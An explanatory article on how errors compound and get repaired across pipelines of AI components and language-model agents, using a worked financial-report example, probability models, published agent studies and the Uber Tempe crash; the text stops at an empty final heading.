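# How errors spread through pipelines of AI components, and when feedback helps

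## What a pipeline is, and what counts as an error and as feedback

A pipeline, or chain, is a system in which the output of one component is the input of the next. Each component, together with the task it performs, is a stage. When one program transcribes a phone call, a second summarises the transcript and a third sorts the summaries by urgency, they form a three-stage pipeline. The word comes from software design. Biswas, Wardat and Rajan (2022), in *The Art and Practice of Data Science Pipelines*, trace it to Garlan and Shaw, who described systems as processing units ("filters") joined by ordered connections ("pipes"). They also read 71 published descriptions of data science pipelines and found that the definitions of the stages varied. The designer chooses where one stage ends and the next begins, and that choice determines where information can be lost.

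Many of today's chains consist of language models or agents. A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate, summarise or otherwise process language. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, uses tools and exchanges messages with other agents or people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight. What passes between the stages can therefore easily go unread.

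Pipelines of AI components are older than agents. Language-processing software used to split a text into words, label each word's grammatical role and then parse the sentence, with a separate model for each step. Speech translation used a similar chain, called a cascade, in which one model transcribes the speech and another translates the transcript. In the classical self-driving car, a perception module finds the objects on the road, a prediction module forecasts where they will move, a planning module chooses a path and a control layer turns the path into steering and braking (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) reports that Baidu's Apollo driving system combined 18 machine-learning models. Engineers in both translation and driving then tried to train the whole chain as one system. For driving, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End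 Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to brittle interfaces, since a perception module can score well on detecting objects without helping planning much. In translation, however, *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 6 language models that take speech directly with 16 other systems, 12 of them cascades, and found cascades the most reliable overall, though the newest single models matched or beat them in some cases. Language models also made chains easy to build, because a written instruction is enough to define a stage. *AI Chains* (2021) introduced the idea of feeding the output of one language-model step into the next, and software frameworks now let developers chain agents with assigned roles, such as the researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer in *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026).

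### Handoffs and one-way chains

A handoff passes one stage's output, along with any accompanying context, to the next stage. Earlier stages are called upstream and later ones downstream. The context matters as much as the output because what the next stage can detect depends on it. For example, a stage that copies figures out of a document can pass on the numbers alone, the numbers with page references, or the numbers with the whole document.

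In a one-way chain, no stage receives information from later stages. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a more restrictive arrangement, called strict, in which every stage after the first receives only its predecessor's output. A one-way chain need not be strict, because it can also pass the original document forward to every stage.

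Giving later stages access to the source can raise accuracy without any feedback. Bu and colleagues planted an error in the first of four stages, on 120 arithmetic word problems, and then gave the other three stages the original problem as well. Accuracy rose by 23 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, although no stage sent anything back to an earlier one. So when a design with feedback beats a strict chain, some of the gain may come from a second look at the source. Bu and colleagues note that a stage given the whole of a short maths problem can just solve it, which makes the repaired chain in effect a single model call. Rereading a long document at every stage also takes much more computation.

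### Four stages and one wrong figure

One example of a pipeline turns a company's annual filing into a short report for investors. An extraction stage copies figures from the filing, a computation stage calculates changes from those figures, a writing stage turns the results into prose, and a review stage approves the prose or objects to it. The stages run in a strict one-way order. Singh and Pawar tested a pipeline with this structure on real filings, but the company here is imaginary to keep the arithmetic simple.

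In the filing, revenue rises from $100 million to $108 million and costs rise from $60 million to $63 million. The extraction stage copies this year's costs as $69 million but copies everything else correctly.

| | From the filing | With the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 → 108 (+8%) | 100 → 108 (+8%) |
| Costs | 60 → 63 (+5%) | 60 → 69 (+15%) |
| Profit | 40 → 45 (+12.5%) | 40 → 39 (−2.5%) |

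The error changes one number by less than 10%, but it makes a good year look bad. The computation stage correctly divides 69 by 60. The writing stage produces a clear paragraph about costs outpacing revenue. The review stage doesn't have the filing, so it checks the prose only against the numbers quoted there, finds them consistent, and approves the paragraph.

An error can spread through a pipeline without causing a crash. *SHIELDA* (2025), which catalogues what goes wrong in agent workflows, gives an example under error propagation in which an image detector labels a tomato as an apple. The planning component then bases its actions on that label, and no explicit failure signal appears.

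### Three ways to be wrong

Whether a stage in the reporting chain produced a wrong output depends on what the output is compared with. All four stages' outputs are wrong compared with the filing, but only the extraction stage's output is wrong compared with what that stage received. Both comparisons are legitimate, but arguments about blame become confused when people switch between them without noticing.

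A stage makes an error when its output is wrong given its own input, as when the extraction stage wrote 69 where the filing had 63. A stage inherits an error when it receives one from upstream and passes it on unchanged, as when the 69 reappears in the computation stage's table and later in the prose. A stage can also process a wrong input correctly and produce a false output that appears nowhere upstream, as the computation stage did when it derived the 15%.

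The 69 and the 15% can appear in the same table, but they need different treatment. Anyone with the filing open can see within a minute that the 69 is wrong. The 15% isn't in the filing, so a reader has to redo the calculation to catch the error. Rerunning the computation stage doesn't help, because the same inputs give 15% every time.

This sorting works well for ordinary software. Kästner and colleagues describe a tax program in which one component computes adjusted gross income, another computes deductions and a third writes the return. Some deductions depend on income, so a wrong income figure can produce wrong deductions. They would not blame the deductions component, because it worked correctly for the input it got. They can judge this because a specification defines the right output for every input.

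A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, has no such specification. Kästner and colleagues describe a case, published by Nushi and colleagues in 2017, in which three models in a row write captions for photographs. The first, a visual detector, reports a blender with low confidence in a picture that contains none. The second turns the list of detected words into hundreds of candidate sentences, including "A blender sitting on top of a cake", and the third picks that sentence. The blender is clearly the detector's error. The second model's sentence uses the words supplied, but people do not normally speak of blenders as sitting, and no rule determines whether the sentence is correct for its input. With learned components, people therefore have to judge whether an output is a new error or a correct response to the wrong input.

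An output can also depart from its input and be right about the world. For example, if the computation stage also had the filing, it might notice the mismatch and use 63. To make this kind of repair, a stage must disregard part of what it received. An instruction to use only the supplied figures is a sensible guard against invented numbers, but it also rules out this repair.

A wrong input can also be a wrong task rather than a wrong fact. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 agent runs that had ended in a wrong output or no answer. In one of the systems, CaptainAgent, 20% of the failed runs went wrong at the start because the agent in charge gave the group the wrong task. The group could then have done everything right and still failed.

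Counting errors by the stage that made them is laborious but possible. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) tested several language models as planners and counted the errors each introduced in that role. GPT-4o introduced an error in about 40% of cases on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, and in 11% of cases on code generation. An error rate therefore depends on both the component and its task, and a model that does well in one chain may do badly in another. The four designers and developers in the case studies of *PromptChainer* (2022) had to debug the interactions between steps as well as the individual steps.

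### Feedback, and reports that change nothing

A check is a test of a stage's output that can accept, reject or flag it. The review stage is a check, though a weak one without the filing. Feedback is information that goes from a later point in the chain to an earlier one and can change what the earlier stage does. Rework is a stage doing its task again after feedback.

A check does not have to produce feedback. Suppose the review stage does flag the 15%, printing "cost growth unusually high" above the report. The warning may help an attentive investor, but the report still contains the 69, and the review stage sends nothing back to the extraction stage.

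In education research, Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, builds on Ramaprasad's 1983 definition, under which information about the gap between actual and desired performance is feedback only when someone uses it to alter the gap. Sadler calls information that isn't used this way "dangling data". It results when someone only records the information, passes it to a person who lacks the knowledge or power to act, or reduces it to a grade that doesn't show the student what to change. The same thing happens in a pipeline when nobody opens a log file, or when an alert goes to a manager who cannot edit the pipeline. It also happens when an extraction stage that copied forty figures gets back only "rejected", which doesn't indicate which figures to recheck. The final check in one arm of Singh and Pawar's experiment is another example, because it could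 detect errors but not correct them.

For chains, it helps to loosen Ramaprasad's condition slightly and count information as feedback if it *can* change what the earlier stage does. If the extraction stage receives a precise correction and writes 69 again, then on the strict reading no feedback took place. Counting this as failed feedback is more useful because one can then measure how often feedback fails. "Feedback loop" is an even broader term. Bengio and colleagues use it for any process in which a system's outputs return to it as inputs, whether or not anything judges their quality.

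### Within a run and across runs

A run is one pass through the chain, from one filing to one report. Feedback within a run changes the report in progress. For example, the review stage can reject the draft and have the extraction stage read the filing again. Feedback can also come earlier. *AgentAsk* (2025) proposes that agents request verification of a doubtful value at the handoff, before they build on it. The computation stage would request the source of the 69, and the misreading could come to light before the writing stage starts. This takes a message or two, whereas a rejection at the end means running several stages again. Neither kind of feedback changes the extraction stage, so it processes the next filing with the same weaknesses.

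Feedback across runs changes the stage itself. A developer who sees the extraction stage repeatedly take costs from the neighbouring column can rewrite its instructions or retrain the model on corrected examples. This doesn't fix the report the investors already have, but it affects every later report. Conventional machine learning has long worked this way. In the general pipeline that Biswas and colleagues assembled from the literature, deployment includes monitoring the model's performance and sending feedback to the model-building stages. They also examined the code of 105 small pipelines from the competition site Kaggle, which ran more or less straight through, and 21 mature projects on GitHub, which had a more complex structure with feedback loops.

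A mistaken objection within a run spoils one report, but a mistaken change to the instructions can spoil all the later ones, perhaps for a long time before anybody notices. The advantage of feedback across runs is that a developer with a hundred rejected reports can tell a recurring error from a one-off, which nobody can do from a single report. The same message may also work as feedback within a run but not across runs, or the reverse. A rejection that sits in a log is dangling data for today's report, but it becomes feedback next month if a developer reads the log and acts on it.

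### What should flow back

Suppose, then, that the review stage objects to the 15% and that the chain allows it to send the objection back. The nearest recipient is the writing stage, which can only find better words for a false number. The computation stage will repeat its sum. Only the extraction stage has the filing, and nothing in the finished prose marks it as the source of the trouble. Real failures can start even further away: in the runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced, the median distance between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom was five hops. (All of those runs failed, so the figure describes fatal errors and leaves out any that a later stage repaired.)

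The objection might do more good if it went to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and sees their results, or to the person who maintains the instructions. It could contain a verdict, a reason, or a proposed value that may itself be wrong. It could also come from somewhere else, such as a check directly after extraction, where the 69 is still a plain number that one can look up. Every message sent back takes time and may spoil work that was right. But if nothing is sent back, the overall success rate falls with each imperfect stage, because the stages' success rates multiply along the chain. The designer of a chain therefore has to decide what should flow back, from where, and to whom.

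## How errors accumulate when information flows only forward

Suppose each stage of a one-way chain does its task correctly with probability p, the stages fail independently, and the final output is correct only if every stage was. The chance of a correct output after n stages is then p^n. With ten stages that are each correct 95% of the time, the final output is correct about 60% of the time. With a hundred stages at 99%, that falls to about 37%.

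*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that if each of n stages has an error rate ε = 1 − p, the chain's success rate is at most e^(−εn), and almost equals it when ε is small. Since εn is the average number of errors per run, a chain that averages one error per run finishes without errors about 37% of the time, whether it has 100 stages at 99% reliability or 1,000 at 99.9%.

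When the stages differ in accuracy, the accuracy of the whole chain is the product of their individual rates. If the extraction stage of the reporting chain gets 90% of filings right, the computation stage 99% and the writing stage 98%, then 87% of the reports are right. A perfect computation stage would raise that to 88%, while halving the extraction stage's error rate would raise it to 92%.

The same rule gives the maximum length of a chain for a required success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive that a chain can have about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate drops below s. For a 50% success rate, the limit is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. For an 80% success rate, the limits fall to 22 and 223 steps. Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long at any required success rate.

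### What the product rule assumes

Using the same p for every stage is the least harmful of the assumptions. If five of ten stages are right 99% of the time and the other five 91%, the average is still 95%, and the chain succeeds 59.3% of the time instead of 59.9%. Some language models also make errors more often when their own earlier errors are in their context, but this doesn't change the chance of an error-free run, because such a run has no earlier errors.

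Whether the stages fail independently matters far more. If ten stages are each wrong on 5% of filings and all fail on the same ones, perhaps the badly scanned ones, 95% of the reports come out right. If no two stages fail on the same filing, only 50% do. The product rule, p^n, gives 60%, which lies between these extremes, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats it only as a baseline.

Shared difficulty is probably the more common case, and it makes the product rule too pessimistic. Suppose half the filings are so easy that no stage ever gets them wrong, and on the other half each stage is right 90% of the time. The average per stage is again 95%, but ten stages now succeed on 67% of filings. Fifty stages succeed on 50%, while the product rule predicts 8%. Late stages would also look more reliable on average than early ones, even though they aren't, because nearly all the hard filings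 have already gone wrong and the ones still correct are mostly easy.

Under the rule, any error also makes the whole pipeline fail. But if an extraction stage miscopies a figure nobody uses, the report is still fine. If only one error in five affects the result, a 1% error rate per stage is effectively 0.2%, and a pipeline of a hundred stages succeeds 82% of the time.

### When later stages repair some of the errors

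The remaining assumption is that later stages never repair an error. To drop it, suppose the work is either right or wrong after each stage. Each stage turns right work wrong with probability u, and wrong work right with probability r, the repair rate. If w is the share of runs that are wrong after one stage, the share after the next is w(1 − r) + (1 − w)u. Over many stages, this share approaches u/(u + r), where new errors and repairs balance.

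With u = 0.05 and r = 0.3, that is 14%:

| Stages | Wrong without repair | Wrong with r = 0.05 | Wrong with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 14% |

A chain with a fixed error rate eventually becomes useless as it gets longer, unless errors are repaired. Repair puts a ceiling on the share of wrong outputs, and after the first few stages, adding more barely raises that share. The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the new-error rate u to the repair rate r, so doubling r lowers it as much as halving u. Either change lowers a 14% ceiling to just under 8%.

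Some errors cannot be repaired, such as a payment to the wrong account. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a third state for these. In its example, at each step, clean work becomes contaminated with probability 0.03 and contaminated work fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without repair, and about 60% do with a repair rate of 0.25. But repair no longer puts a ceiling on the probability of failure. Even with that repair rate, only about 1% of runs survive 1,000 steps, because each spell of contamination carries some risk of an irreversible failure.

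The cleanest measurement of r comes from an experiment in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), in which two versions of a model were given the same 191 unfinished runs, each containing a failed tool call. The base model corrected the call in its next action 27.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, it did so 41.4% of the time. If 5% of steps introduced a new error, these rates would put the ceiling at about 16% and 11%, respectively. But a failed tool call usually produces an error message, so it's among the easier errors to notice.

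*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of errors in 1,259 runs of agents that browsed the web or operated desktop programs. Language models annotated the runs, and three researchers verified every annotation. Of 1,403 errors, the agents repaired 725 without outside help. On tasks that were mostly desktop work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. These percentages include repairs made at any point before the run ended, so they can't stand in for r, which is a rate per step.

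The results on the desktop tasks show that a single value of r, the chance of repairing an error at each step, is too simple. The typical successful repair took two steps, which fits an r of about 0.3. At that rate, 97% of errors would be gone within ten steps, but 45% were still there when the run ended. Some of these must have come too late for the agent to react, but the pattern looks more like two kinds of error, one that agents fix almost at once and one that they hardly ever fix.

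*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) models tool use with separate repair rates for malformed calls, which the software rejects, and for well-formed calls that do the wrong thing and run silently. Suppose new errors arise in 5% of steps, half of them conspicuous with a repair rate of 0.5 and half silent with a rate of 0.05. Using the average repair rate for a new error, 0.275, would give a ceiling of 15%. The true ceiling is 35%, and nine in ten of the wrong runs contain a silent error. A test that plants only conspicuous errors would therefore make a chain look much safer than it is.

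Repairing most of the errors in a run may also achieve little. In runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. Harder tasks presumably produce more errors that are difficult to repair, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the repairs themselves contributed. But the figures are consistent with a single unrepaired error often being enough to spoil the result.

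Agents need something to compare a faulty output with before they can repair it. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined agents whose model outputs were corrupted by hardware faults. The agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, sometimes by noticing that the change they wanted to make had not happened and sometimes by comparing the call with the tool's written specification. They never recovered when the model got stuck repeating one token (a word or piece of a word), partly because the test software ended the run as soon as a turn contained no valid action.

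### The data processing inequality

In a strict chain, a stage's output can't contain more information about the source than its input did, however capable the stage is. Let X be the source, Y the first stage's output, and Z the output of a second stage that sees only Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. By the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, I(X;Z) can't be greater than I(X;Y).

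The proof takes two lines. One can count the information that Y and Z together hold about X by starting with either of them:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about the source once Y is known. It is zero because the second stage worked from Y alone. The last term, the information Y adds once Z is known, can't be negative. So I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y), and the same argument applies at every later handoff.

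In a row of relays, each relay receives a single bit, 0 or 1, and passes it on, but independently flips it with probability q. The last bit is wrong if the number of flips is odd. If the bit is wrong with probability w after one relay, it is wrong with probability w(1 − q) + (1 − w)q after the next, so 1 − 2w is multiplied by 1 − 2q at each relay. Since 1 − 2w starts at 1, the bit is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2q)^n)/2 after n relays.

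With q = 0.05, the chance that the bit is wrong is 5% after one relay, 33% after ten and almost exactly 50% after fifty. The information about the original bit falls from 0.71 bits after the first relay to 0.09 after the tenth and almost nothing after the fiftieth. The middle column of the table above shows the same percentages, because a relay that flips a wrong bit repairs it, so r and u are both 0.05 here. These repairs happen by chance, and they are common only because a bit can be wrong in just one way. A wrong cost figure will almost never change back to 63 by accident.

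Strict chains can still repair some errors, because the inequality limits information, not accuracy. Suppose the extraction stage passes on three of this year's figures from the filing: revenue of 108, costs of 69 and profit of 45. The computation stage can detect an error because 108 minus 69 is 39, not 45. If it also has evidence that the revenue and profit figures are right, it can calculate that costs were 63. The handoff contained enough information for this correction because the extraction stage had passed on more figures than strictly necessary. If it had passed on only revenue and costs, no later stage could have detected the error.

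The limit disappears when a stage has another route to the source. If the tenth relay copies the original bit instead of the ninth relay's version, it is wrong 5% of the time, regardless of earlier errors. If each relay consults the original one time in five, at random, the error rate settles at 18% instead of 50%. This explains how the later stages in the experiment by Bu and colleagues could recover from a planted error once they had the original problem. If the filing happened to be in a language model's training data, the model has another route too, but designers should not count on that.

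Agents that operate a computer usually see the screen again after each action, so they keep receiving new information about the state of their work. Some of the repairs that Duan and colleagues counted would have been impossible without this information. A repair rate measured on such agents is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a chain where each stage receives only the previous stage's summary.

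### Are language models bound to fail at long tasks?

The product rule is also the basis of a well-known argument against language models in general. The AI researcher Yann LeCun presented it at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) restate the argument in *Beyond Exponential Decay* before disputing it. If each token has an independent probability e of being an error, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as the text gets longer. With e at 1%, a text of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens is correct 0.004% of the time.

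How far errors accumulate depends largely on whether a model can undo an early one. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) holds that the model cannot roll one back by itself. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar mathematical assumption, that extending two texts never brings them closer together. This is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce a reference text, since a wrong token stays in the text, but people usually want a correct answer. If a model writes that costs were 69, finds that the profit doesn't add up and then writes "costs were in fact 63", the text contains an error but the result is correct. The autoregressive design guarantees only that errors stay in the text, while the argument requires them to stay in the result.

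Arbuzov and colleagues mainly object that some tokens matter more than others. They divide a text into k key tokens, where an error has real consequences, and the rest, which grammar and context make easy to predict. If errors in the rest are negligible, the chance of success is (1 − e)^k, where e is the error rate on key tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens with 20 key ones and a 1% error rate on those, the chance of success is 82%.

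This objection holds only if k grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens depended on distant context. If that share stays the same as texts get longer, k grows in proportion to n and success still decays exponentially, though more slowly, falling to 40% at 1,000 tokens and 0.01% at 10,000. Arbuzov and colleagues offer the slower growth of k as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

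Sinha and colleagues reply by accepting LeCun's assumptions for their calculation, including the one that rules out repair, and applying the horizon formula. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length that a model can manage. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step extends the even-odds horizon from 69 steps to 138, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. A series of ever smaller gains in accuracy can thus produce exponential growth in length. The product rule still holds, but it does not show that models are "doomed", because for any task of finite length there is an error rate low enough to complete it, and whether models reach that rate has to be measured.

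### Measured task lengths

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors accumulate on a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the matching numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps. They then looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning managed no more than six.

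By the product rule, an 80% success rate over 2,176 steps implies about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. Each step takes at least a few tokens, so the error rate per token is even lower, far below the 1% in the usual illustration. Either GPT-5 makes very few errors on this task or it repairs most of them before it answers; this result doesn't show which. Sums also make the test easier, because a model can add the numbers in any order and doesn't have to finish each step before starting the next.

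More realistic evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every 207 days, and the 80% horizon about every 204. The best model in that analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) used a later release of METR's data and counted ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes.

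Growth like this is hard to reconcile with the claim that compounding errors keep language models from long tasks, but errors may still be compounding. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the simplest form of compounding fitted the early data about as well as METR's curve. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, which is the product rule with minutes in place of stages. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one day completes half of one-day tasks and a quarter of two-day tasks. When models improve, the half-life gets longer, but the success rate still falls exponentially with task length.

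If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would also be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR found it to be a quarter to a sixth, so success falls off more gradually than an exponential curve, with more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull. Its shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls over time. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the one for humans was 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

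Zhao showed that the data can't support this conclusion. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hard ones drop out of the successes early, and the average curve flattens even when the risk within each task is constant. The late stages in the example of easy and hard filings only seemed more reliable for the same reason. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. If the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at an hour-long task that is equally hard per minute. If agents succeed on both of two attempts at 30-minute tasks more often than they succeed on one attempt at hour-long tasks, the risk rises during a task. If they do so less often, the risk falls. Zhao applied a general version of this comparison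 to METR's records and found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the earlier release, the data suggested a rising risk.

The evidence for a rising risk is shaky. In the later release, the rise appeared for most of the strongest models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none when he used only tasks with measured human times or only tasks with estimated ones. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If they are harder, the same pattern would appear even if agents didn't become more error-prone as they worked. Zhao notes that settling the question would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

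The choice of curve matters greatly for anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about half a minute if its failures followed a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. Ord notes that METR's own curve gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the Weibull does, and that both fit the data almost equally well.

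## What is lost and added at each handoff

The models in the last section treat work as right or wrong after each stage. They leave out what happens to a particular error when the next stage receives it, which depends partly on what else the handoff contains.

### The fates of an error

Suppose again that the extraction stage has written 69 for this year's costs, where the filing has 63. The computation stage can copy the 69 into its table, passing the error on unchanged. It can also use the 69 to calculate a new claim, that costs rose 15%, which amplifies the error. The 69 is only about 10% too high, but the growth rate is three times the true one, because an error that is small relative to a total can be large relative to the difference between two totals. If the report covers only revenue, the computation stage drops the 69 as irrelevant and the error does no harm. If the handoff includes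 a profit figure that doesn't fit the 69, the stage may repair the error.

Several of these can happen to the same error. If a later stage corrects the 69 but leaves the 15%, the report contradicts itself, though a careful reader could notice the contradiction.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed natural errors, those models make on their own, through 250 chains of two language models and 250 chains of three. The models wrote about ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and everything the earlier models had written, so the chains were one-way but not strict. The researchers split every text into single factual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning a fluent statement without factual support. The score combines a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgment.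 They then matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next model's text.

| What happened to the claim | First handoff | Second handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened (closer to the facts) | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error carried on | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| True claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% |

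About half of these claims became correct or less wrong at the first handoff, and 59% did at the second. Amplification was fairly rare. But the method misses errors built into new claims, because it matches each claim to a single counterpart. A wrong claim that leads to two more still counts once.

In the chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 between the first text and the last. Factual accuracy, which the study scored separately, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. A text can lose hallucinations just by losing content. If an answer makes ten claims, two of them wrong, and the next model deletes both along with three true ones, the share of wrong claims drops from 20% to zero, but the answer has also lost three of its eight true claims.

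The handoffs probably don't explain the whole drop in the score either. GPT-5.3's average over the experiment equals the average score of the first texts, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the final score of the three-model chains. So it seems that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA last, and part of the drop may come from the change of model. A comparison of six different orders helps to separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.33 or 0.34, against 0.42 when it went first. This drop of 0.08 to 0.09 for the same model is somewhat more than half of the 0.15 drop in the main experiment.

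### What a handoff leaves out

When the extraction stage passes on only "69", it drops the uncertainty about the number, the other possible readings, the number's provenance (where it came from and how) and the filing itself. Similar information is lost when managers pass on a conclusion without its evidence.

Suppose the filing is a bad scan. The extraction stage thinks that the blurred figure is 69 with a probability of 55% and 63 with a probability of 45%. The computation stage also receives the company's commentary, which describes a good year. Say that companies with costs of 63 write such a commentary 80% of the time, and companies with costs of 69 only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the computation stage multiplies each probability by how well that reading explains the commentary:

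- 63: 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36
- 69: 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11

The probability of 63 is now 0.36/(0.36 + 0.11), or about 77%, so the computation stage uses 63 and gets the right answer. If it had received only "69", it might have detected that the commentary didn't fit, but it would have had no other number to use unless it could query the extraction stage.

Passing on the doubt doesn't help in every case. Among 100 filings like this, the true figure is 69 in 55 of them and 63 in the other 45. If a poor year makes a company write a gloomy commentary with the same 80% reliability, a stage that follows the commentary gets 44 of the 55 right and 36 of the 45. Compared with always answering 69, it corrects 36 answers and spoils 11, so its total rises from 55 to 80.

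This gain depends on well-calibrated probabilities. If the extraction stage reports 95% confidence in readings that are right only 55% of the time, the commentary isn't strong enough to overturn them, and the total stays at 55. If it reports 55% confidence in readings that are right 90% of the time, the computation stage follows the commentary when it shouldn't, and the total falls from 90 to 80.

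Provenance matters for a similar reason. When two independent sources, each right 80% of the time, choose between two equally likely answers and agree, they are right 94% of the time. If one source copied the other, the figure stays at 80%. A stage that receives the number 69 and a paragraph about soaring costs may take the paragraph as confirmation of the number, although another stage wrote the paragraph from that number.

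In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006), Finkel, Manning and Ng argued for passing uncertainty forward. Language-processing pipelines at the time usually passed on only each stage's single best output. The three researchers instead treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a probability model in which each stage's output is an uncertain quantity that depends on the outputs before it.

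Listing every combination of outputs quickly becomes impractical, since ten stages with two alternatives each allow 1,024. Finkel and her colleagues sampled instead. They picked one of the first stage's outputs at random, weighted by probability, ran the next stage on it, picked from that stage's outputs the same way, and continued to the end. After many passes, they took the most frequent final answer.

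Sampling a reading on each pass through a chain can give a better answer than passing on only the most probable reading. Suppose a cost figure has three possible readings: 69 with a probability of 40%, 63 with 35% and 65 with 25%. Revenue is 108 and last year's profit was 40. A chain that passes on only the most probable reading calculates a profit of 39 and reports a fall. But the other two readings give profits of 45 and 43, so the probability that profit rose is 60%, and about 60 of 100 sampled passes will report a rise.

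Finkel and her colleagues tested the method on two tasks: working out who did what to whom in a sentence, and deciding whether one text implies another. Sampling improved on the single-best pipeline in both. No stage had to send anything back to an earlier one, but the whole chain had to run many times. With a language model, a designer can get a similar effect by running each stage repeatedly. But the repeated answers show how consistent the model is, which can differ from how likely it is to be right. If it misreads the scan the same way every time, all the samples will contain the 69.

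### The collision in Tempe

A handoff can also discard information about the past. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed what the car's software had done. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its perception software then changed its classification of her several times, labeling her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

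The label affected the path the software predicted for Herzberg. The software expected a vehicle or a bicycle to travel along a lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It could also use an object's past positions, but it disregarded them whenever the label changed. A single position gives no direction of travel. So although the car had tracked her moving across the road, path prediction kept starting afresh, and the software did not predict that she was moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms.

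Even with the wrong labels, the software could still have predicted the pedestrian's path, because her earlier positions showed where she was going. Uber later changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions after its label changed. The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of its operators.

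### Structured handoffs

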